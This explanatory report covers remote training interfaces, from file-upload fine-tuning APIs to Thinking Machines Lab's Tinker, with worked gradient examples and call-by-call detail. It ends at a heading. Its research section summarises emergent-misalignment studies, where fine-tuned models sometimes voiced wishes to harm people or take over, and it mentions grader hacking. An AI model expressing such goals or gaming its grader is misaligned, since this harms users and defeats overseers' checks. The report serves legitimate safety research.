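# Restricted training interfaces for researchers, from fine-tuning APIs to Tinker

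## What is a restricted training interface?

A restricted training interface is a set of remote calls for training an AI model whose weights stay on the host's machines. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, billions of them in a large language model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. The *host* is the company or laboratory that keeps the weights and runs the model. The *client* is the researcher's program, often a short Python script, which sends the calls and reads the responses.

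Training in this setting nearly always starts from a *base model* that someone has already pretrained on an enormous amount of text. The researcher trains it further to change its behavior, perhaps to teach it a specialty, reward it for correct proofs, or see whether a bad habit persists after correction. With the coarsest interfaces, the client uploads a file of examples and the host runs the whole job, while the finest let the client direct the training one step at a time. *Tinker*, a service that the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, is fine-grained. Its users write the training loop on an ordinary computer, and the company's graphics processors (GPUs) do the heavy computation. Baseten, a company that runs AI models for customers, offers much the same calls under the same names.

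### One training step by hand

A model with a single weight is enough to show what these calls do. A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, "blue" and "green", and the prompt is "The sky is". Suppose also that the earlier layers of the network have boiled the prompt down to one number, x = 2. The weight, w = −0.5, turns that number into a score for "blue", while the score for "green" stays at zero:

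score = w × x = −0.5 × 2 = −1

probability of "blue" = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) = 1 / (1 + e) ≈ 0.27

This calculation of probabilities from the prompt is called the *forward pass*. Researchers mostly work with the natural logarithm of the probability, or *logprob*, which here is ln 0.27 ≈ −1.31. A logprob of zero would mean certainty. Logprobs are convenient because they can be added along a sentence, whereas multiplying the probabilities would produce extremely small numbers.

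Next comes the *loss*, a number that measures how far the output is from what the trainer wants. If the training text continues with "blue", the usual loss is the logprob with its sign flipped, 1.31. The *backward pass* then works out how fast the loss would change if the weight moved a little. That rate is the weight's *gradient*, and for this loss it has a simple form:

gradient = (probability − 1) × x = (0.27 − 1) × 2 ≈ −1.46

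The minus sign means raising the weight would lower the loss. In a real network, the backward pass goes through the layers from last to first and produces one such number for each weight being trained.

The model has not changed yet. The *optimizer step* changes it by moving each weight against its gradient. The learning rate sets the size of the move. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight in this example goes from −0.5 to about −0.354, and a second forward pass gives "blue" a probability of 0.33 and a logprob of −1.11. A training run repeats this thousands of times, with many examples in each step. Tinker uses the Adam optimizer, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *API Reference*. Adam is a common method that also keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients and uses them to set the size of each move. To resume an interrupted run exactly where it stopped, a client needs to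 restore those averages as well as the weights.

A service such as Tinker sells these pieces separately, as *training primitives*. One call runs the forward and backward pass, another takes the optimizer step, and a third samples text by repeatedly drawing a token from the model's probabilities and appending it. Other calls save and load the result.

Tinker trains models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* explains that LoRA leaves each large weight matrix W unchanged and trains two small matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA in place of W. The small matrices make up a *LoRA adapter*, which takes far less memory to train and store than the base model does.

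### The levels of access

The idea of grading access in this way goes back to Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford. At the time, developers were debating which research outputs to publish. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) points out that a file of weights is both information, which people can copy and share, and a tool, which they can use. A developer can therefore let people use the tool, within limits, without giving them the information. The chapter proposes letting users fine-tune a model without receiving its weights, with the developer vetting each modification. It also describes a researcher who uploads an analysis tool for the developer to run on a private model and receives only the results. It leaves open how deep such analysis could go before the results revealed enough to rebuild the model.

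Seven levels cover most of what hosts offer or could offer.

| Level | Who runs the code | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Text in, text out | The host runs the model; the client only writes prompts | Generated text |
| Logprobs | As above | Text, with the logprobs of some or all tokens |
| Upload of a dataset | The host runs its own training code on the client's file | Use of the fine-tuned model, still through the host |
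| Training primitives | The client runs the training loop; the host runs each pass and each optimizer step | Losses, logprobs and samples, after every step if the client wants them |
| The user's code on the host | The host runs the client's program beside the weights | Whatever output the host lets through |
| Download of an adapter | The client, on any machine that has the base model | The adapter file |
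| Download of the full weights | The client runs everything | The model itself |

Calling primitives instead of uploading a dataset moves most of the training decisions from the host to the researcher. When a client uploads a file, the host's program typically chooses the loss from a short menu and runs through all the examples. With primitives, the researcher can intervene between any two steps. They can sample from the partly trained model, grade the answers, write a new loss, train on the better answers, and then check the model again.

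Running the user's code on the host gives still more access, because the code can reach the weights and the *activations*, the intermediate numbers a network computes between prompt and output. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can indirectly run any process they like on the model but cannot copy its parameters. In one arrangement the paper discusses, auditors develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, and the developer then runs the finished tests on the real ones. The paper also warns that a ban on exporting weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to keep a model secret, because a small subset of the weights may be harmless to share, while the products of weights and activations may be enough to reconstruct the parameters.

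The one-weight model shows how this can happen. A client that knows the formula and sees only the logprob of −1.31 can work out the score, −1, but cannot tell whether it came from −0.5 × 2 or from −0.25 × 4. If the host also returns the gradient, −1.46, the client can divide it by the probability minus one to get x = 2, and then work out that the weight is −0.5. In a model this small, the client doesn't even need the gradient, because the distance the logprob moves after an optimizer step of known size gives the same answer, up to a sign. The example shows why it matters so much which numbers a call returns, although the arithmetic is far harder with billions of weights, and how much of it remains feasible has to be measured.

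Downloading an adapter is better treated as a separate permission than as a deeper version of the levels above. Tinker's customers can download the adapters they train and run them elsewhere because the base model is usually public. An adapter for a secret base model would be a set of changes to weights the customer doesn't have, so the customer could run it only through the host.

People who audit AI systems usually classify access as black-box (queries and outputs only), grey-box (some of the internals) or white-box (everything). The literature does not agree on where training interfaces belong. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning among the techniques that need at least de facto white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box, together with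 logprobs, and reserves white-box for custom loss functions and full access to gradients and activations. A client that uses training primitives writes its own loss, which is white-box under the 2026 paper's classification, but the gradients accumulate on the host and the basic calls return no activations. It is therefore more useful to describe such an interface call by call than to give it one of these labels.

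### Why keep the weights on the host?

A host may keep a model's weights on its own machines because they are hard to run, because it sells access to the model, or because their theft would be dangerous. People often confuse these reasons, which call for very different levels of protection.

Most of today's services exist for convenience. *Open-weight* models are models whose weights anyone may download and modify. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that some of them fit on a personal device while others need specialized hardware. In November 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* listed models from 4 billion parameters up to the 2.8 trillion of Kimi K3.1 Pro. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the smallest takes up 8 gigabytes and would load on a good laptop. The largest takes up 5.6 terabytes, not counting the gradients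 stored during training, and few university groups own machines that can hold it. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), Tinker's first users were researchers who already knew how to do this kind of training and wanted to avoid the cost and trouble of managing GPUs. Nobody would lose anything if a call leaked some of the base weights to them, because anyone can download the full set for free.

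Keeping weights secret also protects revenue. A developer that charges for each use of its model loses any customer who gets a copy of the weights. As Anthropic's chief executive remarks in Amodei (2026), *Our position on open-weights models*, using a model whose weights are public costs only the computing power to run it, so any host of that model can charge for little more than computing and service. The owner of secret weights can charge for the model as well. (Amodei was answering people who accused Anthropic of wanting open-weight models banned to protect its business, and he denied that the company had ever advocated a ban.) For this purpose, some leakage is tolerable as long as rebuilding the model from what leaks costs more than paying to use it.

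When the concern is security, the harm falls on people outside the transaction. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how customers use it and shut out those who break the rules. These safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the weights. Anyone with a copy can retrain the model to stop refusing, as Shevlane stressed, and can share the copy, which the developer cannot recall. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, lays out the policy dispute. Supporters of restrictions hope to make misuse harder, for instance in the design of biological weapons. Opponents answer that closed weights make models harder to scrutinize and slow down research, including safety research. A training interface to closed weights is an attempt to make some of that research possible again. It also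 has to meet the strictest standard, because a single complete copy in the wrong hands would defeat the purpose.

A host can have several of these reasons at once. According to Shevlane, OpenAI kept GPT-3 behind an interface partly for commercial reasons and partly out of concern that people would use it to mass-produce disinformation.

Most of the models on today's primitive-level services have public weights. Tinker's list consists largely of open-weight families from other developers, including Qwen, Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek, Nemotron and GPT-OSS, so for these models there are no secret base weights to protect. The security question arises when the same design is used with secret weights.

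Thinking Machines Lab has itself done this, at least briefly. In July 2026 it published the weights of its first model and also offered the model on Tinker (*Inkling*, 2026). Two weeks later, its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argued that developers should widen access in stages because a release is irreversible, and named hosted fine-tuning as one possible stage. The company followed that plan with its next model, which has 594 billion parameters. According to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), customers could fine-tune and sample from the model from November 5, but could not download the adapters they trained until the weights were published. The company planned to publish them the following week, once outside testers had finished their safety checks.

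## What can researchers do when an API accepts only a dataset or a grader?

Before services like Tinker, researchers who trained a model on someone else's machines usually uploaded a file of examples and left the training to the host. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all sold fine-tuning this way for closed models, whose weights the public cannot download. Even with this narrow interface, researchers discovered in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious on unrelated subjects.

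### One job from upload to use

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a complete job. The client uploads a text file of at least ten lines, each containing a prompt and the response the model should give. OpenAI returns an ID for the file, and the client makes a second call that specifies the file, the starting model and the training method. The client can also set three *hyperparameters*, or settings of the training run: the number of epochs (full passes through the file), the batch size (how many examples go into each optimizer step) and a multiplier on the learning rate.

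After that, the client mostly waits and occasionally checks the job's status. The example job in OpenAI's guide trains on 1,700 tokens and takes about 15 minutes, while bigger jobs can take hours. When a job finishes, OpenAI returns a new model name starting with "ft:", which the researcher uses instead of the usual model name when sending prompts. At the end of each epoch, OpenAI also saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model at that point in training, and it keeps the last three.

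The client also gets training metrics. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, which covers many of the same OpenAI models, lists the training loss at each step, the loss on held-out examples at the end of each epoch, and token accuracy, which is the fraction of tokens the model predicts correctly. If the training loss keeps falling while the loss on held-out examples rises, the model is probably memorizing the file. These figures are all averages, so they can't show which examples the model predicts poorly.

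The host keeps the gradients, the activations and the trained weights, including any LoRA adapter, so a tuned model runs only where the host chooses to run it. Microsoft charges by the hour for each deployed tuned model, whether or not it is used, and removes a deployment after 15 days without a call. The customer can deploy the model again later.

### Pairs and graders

Some qualities, such as tone, are hard to capture in a single correct answer but easy to judge when two answers are side by side. For these, hosts added *preference tuning*, in which every example has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. The common method is direct preference optimization (DPO). The host notes how far the logprob of each response has moved since training began and takes the difference:

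g = (rise in logprob of the preferred response) − (rise in logprob of the rejected response)

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^(−βg)))

The constant β sets how sharply the loss changes with g. Suppose the log-probability of the preferred response rises from −20 to −18 and that of the rejected one falls from −19 to −20. Then g = 2 − (−1) = 3, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.55. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, it can fall even when the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one's log-probability falls more. This helps explain the advice in Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* to run ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses first. Google also bills the prompt twice, presumably because the model processes it once with each response.

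In *reinforcement fine-tuning*, the researcher supplies prompts and a *grader*, which scores each response, usually between 0 and 1, instead of model answers. In Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) with Azure OpenAI o4-mini (Preview)*, each training example ends with a reference answer for the grader to use. The host samples several responses to each prompt, grades them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely, as VentureBeat explained when OpenAI opened the method to developers for its o4-mini reasoning model. Tinker's users write this loop themselves.

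OpenAI's *Graders* describes the graders a researcher can submit. The simplest checks whether two strings match. Others measure how similar two texts are, use another OpenAI model to assign a score, or run the researcher's own Python code. A formula can combine several graders. In one example, the model must extract a name and an email address. A name that is nearly right earns partial credit, but the email earns credit only if it matches exactly. The final score is the average of the two, so a response with the wrong email gets at most 0.5.

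The Python grader is the only part of this interface where the researcher's own code runs on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI limits the code to 256 kilobytes and two minutes of running time, with no network access. The code receives the model's response, including any tool calls, and the data for that example, and it must return one number. OpenAI preinstalls some scientific packages, including one for chemistry, so a grader could check whether a proposed molecule is valid. It couldn't query a model outside OpenAI or run an hour-long simulation.

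A model in training may also find a way to score well without doing the task, which OpenAI calls grader hacking. To check for this, OpenAI suggests having human experts score some of the responses too, since a model that has hacked the grader will get high scores from the grader but low scores from the experts.

### Which closed models can still be fine-tuned?

OpenAI is shutting its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. According to OpenAI, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2. Other customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. A tuned model stops working when its base model shuts down, and GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions shut down on January 14, so a model tuned on the last possible day will work for about a week. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as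 the replacement for all four, but by then customers will have no self-serve way to tune it. The reinforcement fine-tuning model, o4-mini, and its tuned versions shut down earlier, on October 23, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

Microsoft keeps its own timetable for OpenAI's models. In May 2026, it offered supervised and preference tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini, with GPT-5 in a private preview. In June, it listed October 14 as the retirement date for the GPT-4.1 family. Microsoft had earlier extended training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but only for existing customers (*Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, 2026).

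Google still accepts fine-tuning jobs for closed models. The examples in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* use Gemini 3.5 Flash, and customers can set the adapter size, the number of epochs and the learning-rate multiplier. But new models have not always become tunable in time to replace old ones. In the forum thread *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer who ran a service on tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was due to shut down in June 2026, could find no newer Gemini model to tune.

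Amazon's model-hosting service, Bedrock, let customers fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, which was Anthropic's smallest model. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) called Bedrock the only fully managed way to fine-tune Claude. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, new fine-tuning jobs on Claude 3 Haiku had to stop in the main regions on March 10, 2026, and the model shut down there on September 10. Amazon also lets customers fine-tune its own Nova models, including Nova 2 Lite, according to AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*.

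### A discovery that needed only a file

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. They made one pass through the data at twice OpenAI's default learning rate, with a batch size of 4, for a total of 1,500 optimizer steps. For comparison, they trained another copy on secure code. They then asked both models questions unrelated to code, such as what they would do as ruler of the world.

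The model trained on insecure code sometimes said it wanted to harm people or take over the world, while the one trained on secure code did not. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. The misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure better indicates how broadly the behavior spread, though even 6% is high for a model whose training data never mentioned harming anyone.

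An interface that accepts only a file was enough because the experiment depended on a difference between two files. Both jobs used the same training program and settings, so OpenAI did not have to reveal its default learning rate or any other details of the program.

Comparing models across hosts is harder. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment with GPT models through OpenAI's API and with Qwen models through Tinker. On a 100-point alignment scale, GPT-4.1 scored 93.6 after training on secure code and 41.9 after insecure code. Qwen3-235B scored 82.1 and 61.0. GPT-4.1 fell much further, but that doesn't show it is the more fragile model. OpenAI's learning-rate multiplier applies to a default that OpenAI sets, whereas the Qwen runs used an explicit learning rate. The trained weights may differ too: Costa and Vicente describe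 OpenAI's jobs as training all the weights, while the Qwen runs trained LoRA adapters. (Microsoft says it uses LoRA for its fine-tuning, including of OpenAI models.)

Researchers could answer some of the next questions by changing the training file again. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) mixed insecure code with examples of helpful and harmless behavior. The resulting models seemed fine on the standard questions, but when a system prompt set up a coding context, models trained on more insecure code gave more misaligned answers. The pattern held for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1.

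Researchers need checkpoints from partway through training to see when the misalignment appears. OpenAI saves them only at the end of each epoch, so a one-epoch run yields just the finished model. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore used 12 open-weight models, training each for about 40 larger steps and saving it every few steps. Only two of the 12 became misaligned consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of its eventual skill at writing insecure code by step 8, but showed no significant misalignment until later. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill.

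With GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein could do little except lower the learning rate. Cutting it to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable product of training for too long, but their own medical experiment makes that hard to accept as a general rule. When they trained on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, so early that no stopping point that avoided misalignment kept 90% of the skill. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules on one narrow task and found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss.

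To find out what had changed inside the model, researchers needed its activations. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had them for GPT-4o because they worked at OpenAI. They compared the model before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into more interpretable features. They named the feature that stood out the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original model's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed such answers. They also had a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became misaligned to a similar degree, so the effect doesn't depend on safety training. Outsiders had no such access to GPT-4o. Costa and Vicente did their own activation analysis on Qwen3-235B, whose weights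 are public.

### What the researcher cannot change

The host sets the loss function. The researcher chooses between supervised, preference and reinforcement methods, and at Microsoft can also give each assistant message a weight of 0 to exclude it from training or 1 to include it. These options don't allow an experiment Costa and Vicente propose, in which a model would train on harmful data while an extra term in the loss kept its role-played questionnaire answers close to the original model's. Adding examples of the original answers to the training file would approximate this, but the researcher can't use the file to make the host train the model to match the original probabilities.

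The host also sets the learning-rate schedule. Researchers can scale the whole schedule up or down with a multiplier, but they can't choose how the rate rises at the start or decays toward the end, or request a checkpoint at step 8. In reinforcement fine-tuning, OpenAI lets them set the model's reasoning effort, but its program samples the responses and controls how the scores change the weights. A Python grader receives one response at a time, so it can't reward a group of responses for differing from one another.

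A researcher can't change the order of operations within a job, but they can partly get around this by chaining jobs, because OpenAI accepts an already tuned model as the starting point for another round. They could train on a small file, sample from the result, choose new examples based on its answers and submit the next file. Each round would need a new job and at least ten examples. Betley's run had 1,500 optimizer steps, and running one job for each step would take about 16 days if every job took 15 minutes, as OpenAI's example job did.

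## How does Tinker work, call by call?

In Tinker, the 1,500 optimizer steps of the insecure-code experiment would be one loop in a Python script instead of 1,500 separate jobs. Each time around, the script requests a forward-backward pass and then an optimizer step, and the host keeps the adapter between calls. Without the setup, such a loop can be this short:

```python
for step, batch in enumerate(batches):
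    scored = trainer.forward_backward(batch, "cross_entropy")
    moved = trainer.optim_step(AdamParams(learning_rate=schedule(step)))
    scored.result()
    moved.result()
    if step % 8 == 0:
        trainer.save_state(f"step-{step}")
```

The researcher writes the function `schedule`, so the learning rate can follow any pattern. The last two lines save a checkpoint every eight steps. OpenAI's file-based fine-tuning doesn't support custom learning-rate schedules or saving checkpoints at chosen steps.

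Thinking Machines Lab's *TrainingClient* documents most of these calls as they stand in version 0.38.0 of Tinker's Python library. The main ones divide the work like this:

| Call | What the client sends | What the host computes and keeps | What returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| `create_lora_training_client` | The base model's name, the adapter's rank, the layers to train, the optimizer | A new adapter on the frozen base model | A handle for the run |
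| `forward_backward` | Tokens, targets, weights and the name of a loss | Gradients for the adapter | The loss, metrics and logprobs |
| `optim_step` | The learning rate and other settings | The updated adapter and the optimizer's running averages | Confirmation of the step |
| `save_state` | A name and, if wanted, an expiry time | A checkpoint for further training | The checkpoint's path |
| `save_weights_for_sampler` | The same | A checkpoint for generating text | The checkpoint's path |
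| `sample` | A prompt, a number of responses and sampling settings | The responses, one token at a time | Tokens and their logprobs |
| `save_weights_external` | A name and, if wanted, encryption keys | A copy of the trained weights in a standard format | The path of the copy |

### Setting up a run

The script starts by creating a *training client*, an object that represents one model in training. The script only has to specify the base model. The adapter's rank, which is the inner dimension of its two matrices, is 32 unless the researcher picks another. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-32 adapter has one 4,096 × 32 matrix and one 32 × 4,096 matrix. Together they hold 262,144 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original matrix.

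The researcher can also choose which parts of the network get adapters. The attention layers move information between tokens, the MLP layers process each position separately, and the unembedding turns the network's final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Tinker trains adapters for all three by default.

Next, the script needs the model's *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens and gives each one a number. The script gets it by calling `get_tokenizer` and converts the text on the researcher's computer, so Tinker receives lists of integers instead of text. A host that copied this design for a secret model would have to give every client the tokenizer, and with it the model's full vocabulary, or do the conversion itself.

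### One supervised step

Tinker's unit of training data is the *Datum*, which holds one example. Suppose the prompt is "The sky is" and the model should answer "blue", followed by a period. The whole sequence has five tokens. As Thinking Machines Lab explains, the researcher makes the input by dropping the last token and the targets by dropping the first, so that every input token lines up with the token that should come next:

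| Input | The | sky | is | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | sky | is | blue | . |
| Weight | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The weights, which are separate from the model's own weights, set how much each prediction counts in the loss. Here the first two are zero because the researcher wants to train the model to answer the prompt, not to write it. Microsoft's fine-tuning service lets customers include or exclude whole messages, while a Datum lets the researcher weight each token separately. A weight of 0.5 would make a token count half as much.

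The script sends a list of these examples to `forward_backward` and names a loss, here cross-entropy. The host runs the base model with the adapter switched on and computes the logprob of each target. If the four logprobs are −6.10, −0.40, −1.31 and −0.22, the loss weights remove the first two and the loss is 1.31 + 0.22 = 1.53. The host then runs the backward pass and stores one gradient for each number in the adapter. The base model's weights are used in the calculation but don't change.

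If the script calls `forward_backward` again before taking an optimizer step, the host adds the new gradients to the stored ones, which is called *gradient accumulation*. In the one-weight model from the start of this report, the prompt "The sky is" with the answer "blue" gave a gradient of −1.46. The same prompt with the answer "green" would give 0.27 × 2 = 0.54. After both calls the host holds the sum, −0.92, and the next optimizer step uses it to move the weight once. A researcher can therefore split a large batch into several calls without changing the result much.

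The calls don't have to use the same loss, either, so researchers could run the experiment Costa and Vicente proposed, which a file-based service can't run. They could call `forward_backward` on the harmful data with cross-entropy, call a custom-loss variant on the questionnaire answers, and then take one step that reflects both losses.

For the optimizer step, the client sends only settings, such as the learning rate. Tinker's version of Adam matches AdamW in PyTorch, the software most researchers use to train models, except that *weight decay*, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step, is off by default. PyTorch applies a little of it by default, so a script that relies on the defaults will train slightly differently when moved to Tinker. Tinker also offers a second optimizer, Dimuon. The researcher must choose one when creating the training client and can't switch during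 the run.

Both calls immediately return a *future*, a placeholder for a result that isn't ready yet. The script later calls `.result()` to collect the result, waiting if the host hasn't finished. Tinker carries out the requests from one training client in the order they arrive, so the script can submit the optimizer step while the forward-backward pass is still running, as the loop above does. If it waited for the first result before sending the second request, the host would do no work for that run while the messages crossed the internet.

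### Do the gradients leave the host?

For a secret model, it matters a great deal whether `forward_backward` returns gradients to the client, and the documentation is ambiguous. The reference and Thinking Machines Lab's *tinker.types*, an index of the library's data types, both list gradients in the result alongside the loss. But `optim_step` takes no gradients as input, so the host must already have them and the client doesn't need them. The examples in the reference print only the loss and the metrics, and Thinking Machines Lab's overview of Tinker describes the host as accumulating the gradients and then using them for the update. "Gradients" in the reference therefore probably means something the host has computed and stored, not numbers the client receives.

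It makes little difference which reading is right while the base model is public. A host with secret weights would have to be sure, because in the one-weight model the returned gradient let the client work out the weight exactly. Returning a full set of gradients at rank 32 would also mean sending 262,144 numbers per call for every adapted matrix of the size above, whereas the logprobs come to one number per target token.

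A related call, `forward`, runs the forward pass without computing gradients. Researchers can use it to measure the loss on examples kept out of training. They can submit these examples one at a time to see which ones the model predicts badly, something they can't learn from the averages a file-based service reports.

### Saving and sampling

The two kinds of checkpoint serve different purposes. `save_state` writes a *training checkpoint*, from which a script can continue training. It can restore the weights alone, in which case the optimizer's running averages start again from nothing, or restore both. Someone using the trained model as the starting point for a new experiment may prefer a fresh optimizer. (Older tutorials do this with `load_state`, which Thinking Machines Lab is phasing out in favor of creating a new training client from the saved state.)

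`save_weights_for_sampler` writes a *sampler checkpoint* for generating text. Sampling needs the adapter but not the optimizer's averages. Adam keeps two averages for each weight it trains, so a training checkpoint that includes them contains about three times as many numbers.

Both kinds of checkpoint stay on Tinker's storage, and the script receives only a path beginning with "tinker://". The researcher can set a checkpoint to expire after anywhere from an hour to ten years, or keep it indefinitely. A colleague with an access token can load a checkpoint from another account, and checkpoints also have a public setting. Two research groups could therefore study the same trained model, and one could continue the other's training, without either downloading any weights. If the base model were secret, this might be the only way for outsiders to replicate a result.

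To test the model, the script opens a *sampling client* for a saved checkpoint and sends it a prompt, again as a list of integers. The settings include a maximum length and a temperature, which controls how randomly the host chooses tokens. At a temperature of zero, the host always chooses the most probable token. By default the sampling client keeps the weights it started with, but an option for reinforcement learning lets it switch to newer ones as training continues.

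Thinking Machines Lab later added sampling through OpenAI's API format. The researcher enters the checkpoint's path in place of the model name, and any testing program written for OpenAI's API can then query the model, even during training. To find when emergent misalignment begins, a researcher could save a checkpoint every few steps and ask each one the same questions.

### What has changed since October 2025

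At launch, Tinker had a waitlist and offered 14 text-only models from the Qwen and Llama families. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) described Tinker as a way to relieve developers of scheduling, GPU allocation and checkpoint handling. In its launch documentation, Thinking Machines Lab said it expected to add image input and full fine-tuning, which trains all of a model's weights instead of an adapter.

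Thinking Machines Lab added image input to Tinker on December 12, 2025, the same day it ended the waitlist. It added two Qwen models that accept images, as well as Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. To demonstrate image input, the company trained the larger Qwen model to classify pictures. With only a few labeled pictures per category, the model did better than DINOv2, a standard vision model. Tinker still trains only LoRA adapters and doesn't offer full fine-tuning.

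By October 2026, Thinking Machines Lab had added more than 20 models, ranging from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters. (The 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro was on the list a month later.) It had also moved the service to newer GPUs twice without downtime. The interface makes this easier because a researcher's script specifies a model but not the hardware it runs on, so the host can replace the hardware without researchers having to rewrite their code.

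Business customers asked for more control over who could see their data and models. They can now divide an organization into projects, give each member a role, connect over a private network, and retrieve an *audit log*, a record of what users did. These features protect the customer, but a laboratory that opened its secret weights to outside researchers would want a similar log to protect itself. It could use the log to notice, for instance, a client that sent millions of odd prompts and never seemed to train anything useful.

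Tinker has few enough calls that AI models can use it by themselves. When Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling in July 2026, it had the model fine-tune itself to write without the letter "e". Inkling planned the job, generated the training data and the evaluation, ran the training through Tinker and loaded the new weights. The demonstration lists 233 added lines across three changed files.

### Which weights can a user download?

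Tinker users can normally download the adapter weights they have trained. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker Cookbook*, a collection of example programs, shows how a script requests a checkpoint archive and saves it to disk.

A newer call, `save_weights_external`, exports the trained weights in a format that other software can read, such as the one used on Hugging Face, a site for publishing open models. The researcher can ask Tinker to encrypt the export for up to ten recipients with age, a file-encryption program. Tinker needs only each recipient's public key. Opening the files takes a matching private key, so someone who broke into the storage system and copied them couldn't read them. The encryption doesn't hide the adapter from Tinker, which needs the unencrypted weights to train and sample from it.

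It also wouldn't protect a secret base model, because the customer is the one who receives the file. That protection depends more on what the file contains. An adapter can be exported as two small matrices, B and A, or merged into the base weights, so that the file contains W + BA for every adapted matrix. Merged files are convenient because they run like any ordinary model. But a customer who had both the merged file and the adapter could subtract BA from the merged weights and recover W exactly. A host with secret weights could therefore never allow merged exports.

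### Inkling 2 Small before its release

Thinking Machines Lab let customers train Inkling 2 Small on Tinker from November 5, 2026, about a week before the planned release of its weights. During that time, customers received losses, logprobs and generated text, as with any model on Tinker, but no parameters, not even the ones they had trained.

During the closed period, the company kept the model's weights secret but little about its design. It announced a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each token passes through only part of the network, with 17 billion of its 594 billion parameters active at a time. A post on a Korean developer forum, PyTorchKR's *Thinking Machines Lab, 활성 17B의 2세대 모델 Inkling 2 Small을 Tinker에 먼저* (2026), added that the model's image encoder had 292 million parameters. The new tokenizer was also already available outside the company, since the post reports a test on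 Korean text in which it needed about 31% more tokens than the previous model's.

Withholding the adapters did customers little harm in the short term, since they had no base model to add them to. But if the safety tests had gone badly enough to cancel the release, the adapters would have stayed on Tinker permanently. The company also had its own reason to withhold them, because the shapes of an adapter's matrices reveal the dimensions of the layers they belong to, and the values in them come from gradients that depend on the base weights. It is harder to tell how much someone could learn from those values, but the company didn't need to work that out if it withheld the file.

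The staged release also gave the company a chance to change its mind. For the first Inkling, Thinking Machines Lab studied the worst the model could do after fine-tuning, and four outside organizations tested it for dangers including help with biological weapons and attempts to escape human control. A hosted period adds evidence from people the company didn't choose, who train the model for their own purposes while the company can still withdraw it. But a week is a short time to gather such evidence, and the company acknowledged that giving more people access also increases the number who could misuse the model.

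The company planned to publish the weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) classed the model as proprietary until then, and PyTorchKR found no weights on Hugging Face on November 7. It is unclear whether the company published them on schedule. Not all of the company's models start out closed. The original Inkling was open from its first day on Tinker, as was the much smaller Inkling 2 Mini, which followed on November 20, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026). Inkling 2 Mini has 26.4 billion parameters and runs on a laptop.

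### The same calls on other hosts

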